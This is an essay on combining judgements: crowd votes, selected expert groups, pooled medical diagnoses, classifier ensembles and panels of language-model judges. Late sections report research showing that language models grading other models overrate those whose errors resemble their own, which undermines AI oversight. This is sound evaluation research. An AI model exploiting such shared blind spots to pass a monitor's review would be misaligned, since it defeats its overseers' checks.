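Miller used 127 multiple-choice tests that he had given to undergraduates over about 20 years. To each test he added an imaginary student who always gave the most popular answer in the class. The imaginary student averaged 86.6%, compared with 61.7% for the real students, and beat the class average by a wide margin in every test. But the best real student in each class averaged 92.1%. The imaginary student came first outright in 15% of the tests, tied for first in another 13%, and had a median rank of third.

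Miller identified the best students with hindsight, so some of their lead was luck. We learn more from the class's own score. If students made their mistakes independently and found all the wrong options equally tempting, the most popular answer to a four-option question in a class of 30 would be right about 99.9% of the time. Miller's classes were wrong on 13% of questions, and he noticed that some questions had a wrong option that appealed to many students. When he reused such a question in a later semester, the same wrong answers were popular again. These students had not copied from one another, and a bigger class would have made the same mistakes.

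Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions to 1,707 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The questions covered 50 subjects, from dog breeds to elections, with 20 on each. On average, more than 100 people answered each question without seeing anyone else's answer. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for the rest.

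On single questions, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile of individuals for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple-choice. Over all 20 questions in a subject, it ranked at about the 86th percentile. Part of this difference comes from ties. If 60% of people choose the right option and so does the crowd, the crowd ties with all of them and ranks only at the 70th percentile. The rest arises because the crowd was more consistent than individuals, who often did well on one question and badly on the next.

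The crowd gained less in subjects with real experts. Hardly anyone was consistently good at estimating retail prices, and the crowd rose from the 62nd percentile on single questions to about the 94th over the whole subject. For the populations of countries, which some people estimated consistently well, the crowd reached only about the 75th percentile, so roughly a quarter of the participants did better than it. Simoiu and colleagues identified these people with hindsight too, but luck is a weaker explanation for good results across many questions.

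The crowd chose the right option in 72% of the multiple-choice questions. With about a hundred people answering, chance can reverse only close results, so on most of the questions the crowd got wrong, people probably found a wrong answer more attractive than the right one.

Numerical estimates can go wrong in the same way. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford reports that a crowd of about 5,000 guessed on average that the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres tall, fairly close to the true 324. The same crowd guessed on average that there were 19.5 Roman emperors, when there were 134. Stafford attributes this error to people counting the famous emperors they can remember.

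Simoiu and colleagues also let some participants see earlier answers before giving their own. Showing them the three latest answers, or three answers from very confident people, made no significant difference. Showing them the crowd's current answer lowered the crowd's success on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%. If the first three people happened to do badly, later participants tended to follow them and the crowd did not recover.

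Simoiu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, with 34 groups of 40 people, that is more relevant to how power is distributed. When a few people in prominent positions controlled the flow of information, the group's accuracy depended entirely on how accurate those few were. When everyone had equal influence, the average estimate improved after people communicated. This result supports Georgiou's preference for dispersed power better than his own argument does, although the experiment varied people's influence on each other's opinions, not their voting power.

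Van Gael and co-authors combined people's answers to a standard IQ questionnaire by majority vote and scored the result as if one person had taken the test. Small groups of similar people scored significantly higher than their most intelligent member. Scores rose quickly as groups grew, then levelled off.

### Small groups with good records

In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. For the next six months, his forecast of economic growth ranked 34th and his forecast of inflation 32nd. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) uses his case to illustrate how hard it is to pick the best judge in advance. The paper, a draft of work they published in 2014, tests a compromise between following one expert and averaging everyone's estimates. The decision-maker ranks the judges by past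 accuracy and averages the estimates of the top few.

Mannes and colleagues tried this on two collections of data. One contained 40 data sets from laboratory studies in which nearly 1,400 people estimated things like temperatures, distances and prices. The other contained about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. In both, they chose the best judges in advance, based on either the latest round or the judges' whole record. The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the average judge's error, so lower is better. The figures for small groups are averages over sizes from two to ten.

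| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best judge in the latest round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Judge with the best overall record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small group, chosen by the latest round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small group, chosen by overall record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Mannes and colleagues found that the judge with the best overall record did better than the average judge but worse than the average of everyone's estimates. This was true for all six economic indicators and for 27 of the 40 laboratory data sets. In the other 13, the single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Small groups clearly beat the single judge in both collections, but their advantage over the whole panel was smaller and depended on their size and on how much history was available. In the laboratory data, a group chosen by overall record needed seven members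 to be significantly better than the whole panel. Among the economists, three were enough if they were chosen by their performance in the latest round.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how correlated the judges' errors were. If all the judges are equally good and unbiased, the correlation is roughly the square of the ratio between the error of a large panel's average and one judge's error. That is about 0.4 for the laboratory estimates and 0.6 for the economists, so even a huge panel would be only as accurate as about 2.5 independent judges in the first case and 1.6 in the second. The economists' errors are highly correlated, presumably because they read the same statistics and an unexpected recession surprises all of them.

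When errors are this similar, most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few judges. At a correlation of 0.62, the average forecast of five economists picked at random would have about 0.83 times the error of a typical economist, against 0.79 for the whole panel. Five who were each about 5% more accurate than average would match the panel if their errors were equally correlated. Past records only have to be slightly informative to identify five such economists, though they are too unreliable to identify the best one.

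People seem to underestimate averaging. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five forecasters who typically missed a film's attendance by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how large the error would be if the committee averaged its forecasts, 67 said 30, the average of the five errors. If the forecasters erred independently and without bias, the error would be about 15. But the best forecaster would do better alone, with an error of 10, and averaging the best two would give about 11. The committee should therefore follow its best member, provided it knows who that is.

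In another of their experiments, 80 students chose which of 11 economists to follow over 24 rounds of forecasting an American interest rate. They saw the economists' past results and earned more if their choices were accurate. Half had to choose between a single economist and the average of all 11, and they chose a single economist 80% of the time. The other half could also average any subset. They used small groups 59% of the time and did slightly better, with an average error of 0.50 against 0.52 for the first half.

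Averaging all 11 economists in every round would have given an error of 0.48. Only 16 of the 80 students did better, as did only three of the economists over the 24 rounds. Averaging the top three from the previous round would have given a slightly lower error of 0.47, but when students chose a small group, they most often chose just two economists. Mannes and colleagues suspect that people add a second economist because they are unsure who is best, not because they understand what averaging does.

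### Choosing forecasters by what they add

Forecasters can build a good record by answering easy questions. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose a measure that corrects for this. They calculate the crowd's score on past events with and without a given forecaster, and call the average difference that person's contribution. On an easy event, removing one person changes little because almost everyone does well. Forecasters contribute most when they are right and the crowd is wrong.

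Budescu and Chen tested this with 1,233 volunteers, who gave probabilities for 104 events in politics, business and similar fields. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and someone who always said 50% would score 75. Budescu and Chen set the weights for each event's forecast using only the other events. Everyone in the table had forecast at least ten events.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| 220 people with positive contributions, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
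| The same 220, with equal weights | 86.5 |
| All 420 people, with equal weights | 83.7 |
| 220 people, weighted by their own past scores | 80.1 |
| All 420 people, weighted by their own past scores | 77.4 |

Weighting forecasters by their past scores worked worse than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen point out that a few extreme predictions can distort a person's score. They also cite earlier findings that weights based on test performance tend to give a few people too much influence. So the museum could lose accuracy by weighting its judges, even though it has tested them. Log-odds weights would also have been risky, because these forecasters were not independent and nobody knew their true competences.

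A stricter test used 90 new events and weights based only on events whose outcomes were already known. Weighting by contribution beat equal weighting on 71 of the new events, with an average score of 87.9 against 83.6. The exception was economics, where it scored 78.6 against 83.7. The economics result may be due to chance, since it rests on only 16 events and about ten contributors, but the method had also helped least in economics in the first test.

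Their second study used professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth made for the European Central Bank between 1999 and 2011. A forecaster who gave each of the seven possible ranges the same probability would score 57.2. For inflation, the average of all the forecasters scored only 57.9. Averaging just the six people with the largest past contributions raised this to 62.6. With fewer than three people, the score fell below both the whole panel's score and the equal-probability score. Budescu and Chen chose the six people in advance but found that six was the best number by looking at the results, so the best number might differ for another panel.

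For economic growth, the whole panel scored 53.4 and the contribution-weighted group scored 54.5, so both did worse than someone who knew nothing. If none of these professionals could predict growth, choosing among them could not help much.

This study also followed the same people long enough to show how stable their expertise was. Of the 76 who made at least ten inflation forecasts, 20 were reliably good and improved the crowd's score in 92% of quarters. Another 39 were reliably poor and improved it in only 16%. Fifteen more had below-average knowledge overall but helped in most quarters, some early in the period and others late. A museum that had chosen one of these fifteen as its expert would have had to notice when that person's skill faded.

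Skill at forecasting inflation was also a weak guide to skill at forecasting growth. About 59% of the forecasters either helped the crowd on both or helped on neither, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two skills were unrelated. Because the link was weak even for professionals forecasting two closely related numbers, it is risky to assume that an expert on one kind of painting is also an expert on another.

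*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared small elite crowds with larger ordinary ones, both in polls and in markets where people traded on their predictions. The elite crowds were more accurate. Polls and markets were about equally accurate and equally good at identifying elite forecasters. Selection also worked in a two-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, where one research group moved the best 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams. But team members could share information and discuss their reasons, so their success is evidence for selection combined with discussion.

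Following one successful person can be a good strategy where skill is visible. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied whether the smarter part of a crowd could be identified in advance. They used fantasy soccer, a large prediction contest that involved both skill and luck. According to Simoiu and colleagues, many players would have done better by copying someone with a good record than by making their own choices.

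### Doctors

Medical decisions are more like the museum's problem, because doctors often have to choose between two options. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist had decided independently whether to recall the patient for further tests, and the researchers knew which patients had cancer. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists, combined their readings by computer and repeated this 2,500 times for each group size.

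The researchers tested simple majority rule and two variants. A quorum rule set the share of votes needed for a recall between the average recall rate for patients with cancer and the rate for those without it. A weighted quorum rule also gave each radiologist a log-odds weight, using half the mammograms to estimate accuracy and the other half to test the result. All three rules were more accurate than the best radiologist in the group, even though the best radiologist tended to be better in larger groups. Choosing that radiologist with hindsight would have favoured the individual in this comparison. Weighting improved accuracy slightly, and most of the gains came from the first nine members.

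On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of patients with cancer and 33.6% of those without. Depending on the quorum, a group of five could recall 86.1% of patients with cancer and about the same share of those without, or recall only 22.6% of patients without cancer and about the same share of those with it. If five radiologists with these average rates had judged independently, a simple majority would have done better, recalling 90.9% of patients with cancer and 21.4% of those without. The radiologists therefore shared some errors, probably because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, but their errors differed enough to make pooling worthwhile.

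According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, pooling dermatologists' opinions on skin lesions also reduced both false alarms and missed cancers.

These groups may have done well partly because their members were similarly good. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* summarises a 2016 study by Ralf Kurvers and others, which used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. The researchers calculated each doctor's accuracy and compared the best doctor in a group with two ways of combining opinions, majority rule and following whoever was most confident. Both could beat the best doctor, but only if the group's members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, combining their opinions made the diagnosis worse. This was true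 for different group sizes and however good the best doctor was.

This fits the theory. If a doctor is right 85% of the time, adding two independent colleagues who are as accurate as each other improves the result only if each is right more than about 70% of the time. Kurvers advises relying on the best diagnostician when abilities differ widely, which is sound if the hospital knows who that is. The researchers could identify the best diagnostician because they had thousands of diagnoses with known outcomes, and they planned to study how to judge a doctor's accuracy more quickly.

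Pooling can also benefit patients, who rarely choose which doctor reads their scan. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021) found that professionals differ in accuracy and in how readily they favour one verdict. Combining their decisions reduced these differences in cancer diagnosis, fingerprint analysis and forecasting. A patient's result then depends less on which doctor they happen to get, even if an outstanding doctor at the hospital could have matched the group.

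Most diagnoses involve more than two options. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied 1,572 teaching cases that 2,069 doctors and medical students had solved on an online platform, the Human Diagnosis Project. Each person could list several diagnoses in order. To combine the lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point each time someone ranked it first, half a point for second place and a third of a point for third place, then added up the points. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

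Individuals were right in 62.5% of cases, randomly chosen pairs in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Some of this gain might arise because some people listed only one or two diagnoses, and a group's list would fill the empty places. But when Barnett and colleagues allowed only one diagnosis per person and one per group, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

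The researchers did not compare the groups with the best individual, although the platform had enough data to rate at least some of its users, since 22 of them had solved more than 100 cases each. The study is strong evidence for asking several doctors instead of one picked at random, but it leaves open whether the best of those 22 could have matched a group of nine.

Later work on this approach has focused on making it practical. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* matched differently worded diagnoses by computer rather than by hand, and tested every possible group of up to ten people on 1,333 cases. MEDICA, a medical trade fair, reported that pooling raised diagnostic accuracy to 76% in research led by Kurvers, with improvements across specialties and levels of experience. In 2025, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*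 extended the research to 2,133 cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors, and found that groups combining people with language models were the most accurate.

### Confidence, seniority and specialist titles

People often have no track record to consult, so they look for other signs of expertise. According to the research that Mannes and colleagues review, people are fairly good at recognising the better members of a group but not the best one, and talkative or confident members often mislead them.

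An earlier study had found that two people who could talk to each other did better on a perceptual task than either did alone. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, got the same benefit without conversation by pairing people's separate answers and taking the more confident answer each time. But when most participants were wrong, this method did worse than following the better member of the pair. Koriat concluded that confidence reflects how widely other people share an answer, whether or not it is right. At the museum, the judges who felt surest about a tampered file could be the ones most convinced by the forged certificate.

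Even on ordinary cases, confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* looked at general practitioners who diagnosed either written cases or actors playing patients. More confident doctors were more often right about the written cases, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy with the actors. Years of experience did not reliably predict accuracy either.

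A specialist title was a little more informative in the study by Barnett and colleagues. It included 166 cases diagnosed by a specialist in the relevant field, such as a heart case diagnosed by a cardiologist. The specialists were right 66.3% of the time, and individual users from other fields 63.9%. Pairs of non-specialists were right in 77.7% of these cases and groups of nine in 85.5%. Without track records to go on, a hospital would therefore have done better with two non-specialists than with one specialist.

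## Ensembles of classifiers and language models

Someone who builds an ensemble of classifiers trains every classifier in it, whereas a hospital has to work with the doctors it has. The builder can deliberately make each classifier slightly less accurate if that makes their errors less alike. Engineers developed several ways of doing this in the 1990s. Researchers now face the same trade-off with language models, which they can question repeatedly or combine in panels.

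### Bagging, random forests and boosting

A decision tree is a classifier that sorts cases using a series of tests. For the museum's paintings, the first test might be whether the signature looks right, and the next how old the canvas is. Changing a few training cases can change the first test, and with it the rest of the tree.

Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, takes advantage of this instability. It draws 1,000 paintings at random from a set of 1,000 labelled ones, putting each painting back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear. It grows a tree from this sample, repeats the procedure perhaps a few hundred times and has the trees vote. A tree grown from such a sample is usually a little less accurate than one grown from all the paintings, but the trees make partly different mistakes.

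The trees still make many of the same mistakes if one feature is much more informative than the rest. If that feature is the signature, nearly every tree will test it first, and nearly all of them will misclassify a painting with a well-forged signature. Breiman's random forests (2001) therefore choose each test in a tree from only a small random selection of features, so many trees have to start with the canvas or the pigments.

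Suppose each tree estimates when a picture was painted with a typical error of 20 years, and the correlation between any two trees' errors is 0.5. The typical error of their average can't fall below 20 × √0.5, or about 14 years, however many trees the museum uses. If restricting the features raises each tree's typical error to 22 years but lowers the correlation to 0.3, the limit drops to about 12 years.

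Boosting chooses each classifier's training data deliberately rather than at random. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the mid-1990s, starts by giving every training case the same weight. Suppose the first classifier gets three out of ten paintings wrong. AdaBoost raises the weight of those three until they make up half the total, so each counts for 1/6 and each of the other seven for 1/14. The first classifier does no better than a coin toss on the reweighted paintings, so the second has to learn something the first missed. AdaBoost then adjusts the weights again for the third classifier, and so on.

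At the end, all the classifiers vote. A classifier that got a share ε of its weighted cases wrong has a voting weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). This is half the log-odds weight, and halving every weight doesn't change the decisions. The classifiers are far from independent, but AdaBoost doesn't rely on independence, because it measures each classifier's accuracy after giving more weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. The ensemble's error rate on the training cases is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all the classifiers. If each gets 40% of its weighted cases wrong, 100 of them together get at most 13% of the training cases wrong, and 300 get at most about 0.2% wrong.

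That limit does not cover new cases, and no method of this kind can correct the labels it learns from. If the museum's records list a forgery as an original, bagging copies the mistake into most of its samples. Boosting may give the forgery more and more weight, because good classifiers keep classifying it as a forgery.

Engineers also tried to combine separately trained classifiers by multiplying their probabilities, as if their errors were independent. Georgiou reports that this had given only moderate results in practice, partly because well-trained classifiers tend to make similar predictions. When probabilities are multiplied, a single bad classifier can also ruin the combined result by giving the correct option a probability close to zero. It does little harm when they are averaged.

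### Many samples from one model

A language model chooses each next word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The simplest way to build an ensemble is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. The samples differ only in their random choices, because the model's training and the wording of the question stay the same.

The samples are independent for any one question, but across questions they share errors, as the judges with the forged files do. As the number of samples grows, accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct.

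Suppose a cheap model answers two-option questions, and each sampled answer is right with probability 0.8 on 70% of the questions and 0.2 on the other 30%. A single sample is right 62% of the time, a majority vote of three samples 65.8%, and a majority vote of seven 68.7%, but accuracy cannot exceed 70% however many samples are used.

If a model gets a sum right in only 35% of its samples but its mistakes are scattered over dozens of other numbers, the most common answer is still correct. Voting therefore works better when mistakes are scattered than when many of them are the same wrong answer.

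### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A program can have one model read several answers and write a combined one, instead of counting votes. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) used this method and found consistently better results when the answers came from several different models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the comparison with one answer from each of six models against six answers from the best model.

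Li and colleagues first used a test in which a GPT-4-based grader compares a model's answers with reference answers. The best of the six models had a win rate of 53.1% on its own. Combining one answer from each model raised this to 59.1%, and combining six answers from the best model raised it to 65.7%. The weakest model had a win rate of 25.4%, so mixing the models greatly lowered the average quality of the answers being combined. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier study had resampled a weaker model.

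A second experiment tested mixing under more favourable conditions. It used three small models, each with its own speciality, and 13 mixtures of six answers. The same general-purpose model combined the answers every time.

| Test | Specialist, one answer | Specialist, six answers | Best of the 13 mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.2% | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning about code (CRUX) | 49.5% | 50.8% | 47.0% |
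| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.6% | 68.4% | 67.6% |

In code and mathematics, one answer from the specialist was more accurate than every mixture of six answers. In mathematics, it was also more accurate than a combination of six of the specialist's own answers, probably because the general-purpose model that combined them was much weaker at the subject. When the mathematics specialist combined the answers, accuracy rose to 69.8%.

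When the questions came from all three subjects and weren't labelled by subject, the best mixture averaged 60.0%, slightly better than the 59.7% from combining six answers from the model with the best overall record. Sending each question to the right specialist and combining six of its answers would have given 62.7%, so most of the benefit of having three specialists comes from choosing the right one for each question.

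Li and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of models and randomness settings to separate the effects of the answers' average accuracy and their diversity. Both improved the result, but accuracy had the larger effect in all three subjects. Its effect was slightly larger than that of diversity in general knowledge and about three times as large in code.

A second model can still help if it is about as good as the first. Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from one model, then added answers from another of nearly equal accuracy, which improved the result by about two percentage points. Adding answers from a model that was five points weaker lowered the result by more than 1.5 points. This pattern matches the theory of weaker newcomers.

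### How alike different models are

A panel of models from different companies varies more than a set of samples from one model, because the companies use different designs and partly different training data. But much of the training text comes from the same sources, and the companies train their models in similar ways.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had announced a link between the two models.

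Part of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, not because of how developers build language models. Miller's students also chose the same wrong options for this reason. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More worryingly, so did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and designs. A museum that picks the most accurate models for its panel may therefore also pick those with the most similar errors.

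Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure compares their agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

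For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions agree on the correct answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in total. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/0.347, or 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that both divide most of their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if their final choices differ.

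Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the group, the higher the average κ. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Shared errors also matter when judges decide separately rather than vote. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank the same job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, since accurate judges would also agree on who is unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model underrates has much less chance of an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

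### Panels of model judges in 2026

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some use a panel of models, hoping that its members' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four tasks. In the first two, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third they chose the better of two explanations, and in the fourth the better of two answers.

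| Task | Effective number of judges | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli picked the best judge after seeing the results, but with 1,000 items luck could hardly explain a 6.5-point lead. The panel compared better with its average member. On the first task the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so a museum that didn't know which judges were more accurate would have gained an average of 4.5 points by using all nine instead of one at random.

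For the first three tasks, the "correct" answer is the one that most of 100 people chose. People were often divided, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, because the errors were just as correlated in the fourth task, which has definite answers. The effective number also rose only to 2.7 on the 179 items in the first task where at least 80% of people agreed.

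All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items of the first task, and they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed.

Changing the wording of the instructions or the amount of randomness barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step increased it, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, estimated from other items with known answers, raised the panel's accuracy on the first task by only 0.2 points. Choosing models from different companies was not enough to make their judgements independent. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to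 1.9.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the first three tasks with 32 models. The effective number was still only 2.0 to 2.2. Li, Yu and Li also compared the panel's votes with the full spread of human answers. Depending on the task, 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would have matched that spread as well as the panel did. They project that doubling the panel to 64 models would add the equivalent of at most about a tenth of a person.

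Choosing the members more carefully helped more than adding them. Li, Yu and Li scored every possible panel of five or seven from the 32 models, on the same three tasks and a fourth about toxic comments. The panel of the most accurate models was never the best, and replacing one or two of its members raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. When they looked for the most varied errors among panels at least slightly more accurate than this one, the models they removed ranked first to sixth in individual accuracy, and those they added ranked 15th to 32nd. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of these gains may be luck, but removing a strong model whose errors duplicate another's makes sense in theory. In Kohli's study, removing Gemini, which was about as accurate as the average judge, similarly improved the panel of nine by 1.3 points.

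A panel can beat its best judge even when its effective number of judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 judges, several of them from the same model family. Their average error correlation was 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. Correlations were 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more to the panel than a new prompt for a model it already had.

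Selection also mattered in forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of forecasting programs with a team of ten professional human forecasters. The ten best programs together finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, even though four of the professionals individually beat every program. All 274 programs together finished 12.08 points behind, and teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten. Mannes and colleagues found the same advantage of small, well-chosen groups among economists.

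### When one model marks another

A museum that wants to test its judges needs an answer key, but a key written by a strong model can produce misleading scores. Kim and colleagues tested several models as markers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted their wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistakes. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down on questions it had got wrong itself. The overrating was often greatest for models from the marker's own company.

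Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 other models without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If an ensemble used such scores to set its log-odds weights, it would give extra weight to models that shared the errors of the judge that scored them.

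### Learning whom to trust

With reliable feedback, a program can find its best judges while it works. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, describe an algorithm that starts with every judge on the committee and gradually removes those that make it less accurate. It works as follows:

1. Every judge on the committee answers the next question, and the majority decides.
2. The algorithm finds out who was right and updates its estimate of each judge's competence, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of questions grows.
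3. When the highest plausible competence of one judge falls below the lowest plausible competence of another, the algorithm calculates whether the committee would do better without the weaker judge and everyone ranked below it.
4. If none of these judges would improve the committee, the algorithm removes them for good. Otherwise they stay, and it continues with the next question.

Telling apart two judges whose competences differ by one percentage point takes about 100 times as many questions as when they differ by ten points. In a simulation with 20 independent judges, whose competences ranged from 0.04 to 0.91, the best committee had nine members and was right 99.2% of the time. After at most 10,000 questions, the algorithm had found a committee that was right 98.0% of the time.

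Liu and Etesami also tested nine small language models. On questions that require common sense, the algorithm's committee reached 80.5%, compared with 78.9% for the best model, phi-4. On school mathematics they used a second algorithm, which learns voting weights, and the committee reached 92.7%, the same as phi-4 alone. Only one other model was right more than half the time, at 79.5%, and phi-4's log-odds weight was greater than that model's, so the committee was in effect using the expert rule of following its best member.

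The theory behind both algorithms assumes independent judges. Liu and Etesami argue that the guarantees still hold when errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only each judge's own competence. But the best committee also depends on which judges share errors. An algorithm that uses only individual competence would keep all six students of one teacher if each had a good record, even though five of them added nothing.

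### What the same money buys

Anyone who can afford a panel or a hundred samples can often afford a single answer from a stronger model instead. The choice depends on their prices and on how far voting can raise the cheaper model's accuracy.

The cheap model from the earlier example is right 62% of the time, and voting can never raise its accuracy above 70%. If a stronger model costs seven times as much per answer and is right 65% of the time, it is better to buy seven samples from the cheap model, because a vote among them is right 68.7% of the time for the same price. If the stronger model is right 72% of the time, it beats any number of cheap samples, and only a limited budget could justify the cheap model. The museum can estimate the 70% limit by sampling the cheap model many times on questions with known answers and counting how often its most common answer is right.

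On the first of Kohli's four tasks, a panel of nine models, each called once, improved on one call to an average model by 4.5 points. One call to the best of the nine brought nearly the same improvement, and that model was more accurate than the whole panel on the other three tasks. A museum with enough test cases to identify the best model would pay for eight unnecessary calls per item if it used the panel. Without enough test cases, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a badly chosen model.

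Li and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, without equalising their price, and found that the best model alone did better than a mixture unless the other models were nearly as good. When no stronger model is available, resampling the best one is often a sensible way to spend extra money on improving accuracy. However, they found that between 6 and 30 samples, additional answers sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

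A museum could also use a cheap panel to decide when to consult an expensive expert. On the first task, Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't, so the museum could accept unanimous verdicts and send the other items to a stronger model. But the panel was unanimous on only 32% of the items, so nine cheap calls per item would save about a third of a call to the stronger model. The arrangement would save money only if the stronger model cost more than 28 times as much per call as an average panel member. The museum would also have to accept that about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong.

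## Capture, effort and equal say

The museum's expert is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of 41 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, is right 90.3% of the time, so accuracy alone gives the museum almost no reason to prefer either. The two arrangements differ much more in how easily a dishonest dealer could corrupt them and in how much reason each judge has to study the paintings. In politics, they also differ in who has a say.

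### Bribing the judges

Suppose a dealer knows which painting is the copy and wants the museum to buy it. If the dealer bribes the expert, the museum is wrong every time. If the dealer bribes one of the 41 judges, the other 40 must supply at least 21 correct votes, which they do 87.0% of the time. The loss of 3.3 points is the probability that the bribed judge is pivotal (5.5%) multiplied by the probability that this judge would have been right (0.6). The expert is always pivotal, so the corresponding loss is 90 points (1 × 0.9). Georgiou's preference for dispersed power makes sense here, though for a reason unrelated to how accurate honest judges are.

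The same reasoning counts against giving the expert a large weight in a mixed group. In a group of the expert and 40 judges who are each right 60% of the time, log-odds weights give 95.2% accuracy if everyone is honest but only 68.9% if the dealer has bribed the expert. Equal votes give 92.0% and 87.0%. Equal votes are therefore safer if the museum thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that somebody has bribed its expert.

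A group's size protects it against only a fairly small number of bribes. If the dealer bribes three of the 41 judges, the group is right 77.8% of the time. Five bribes reduce this to 64.9%, and seven to 49.1%, slightly worse than a coin toss. In a very large group whose judges are each right 60% of the time, the dealer has to buy only a sixth of them, because the correct votes of the honest judges then make up just half of all votes. If the judges were right 90% of the time, the dealer would need to buy four ninths.

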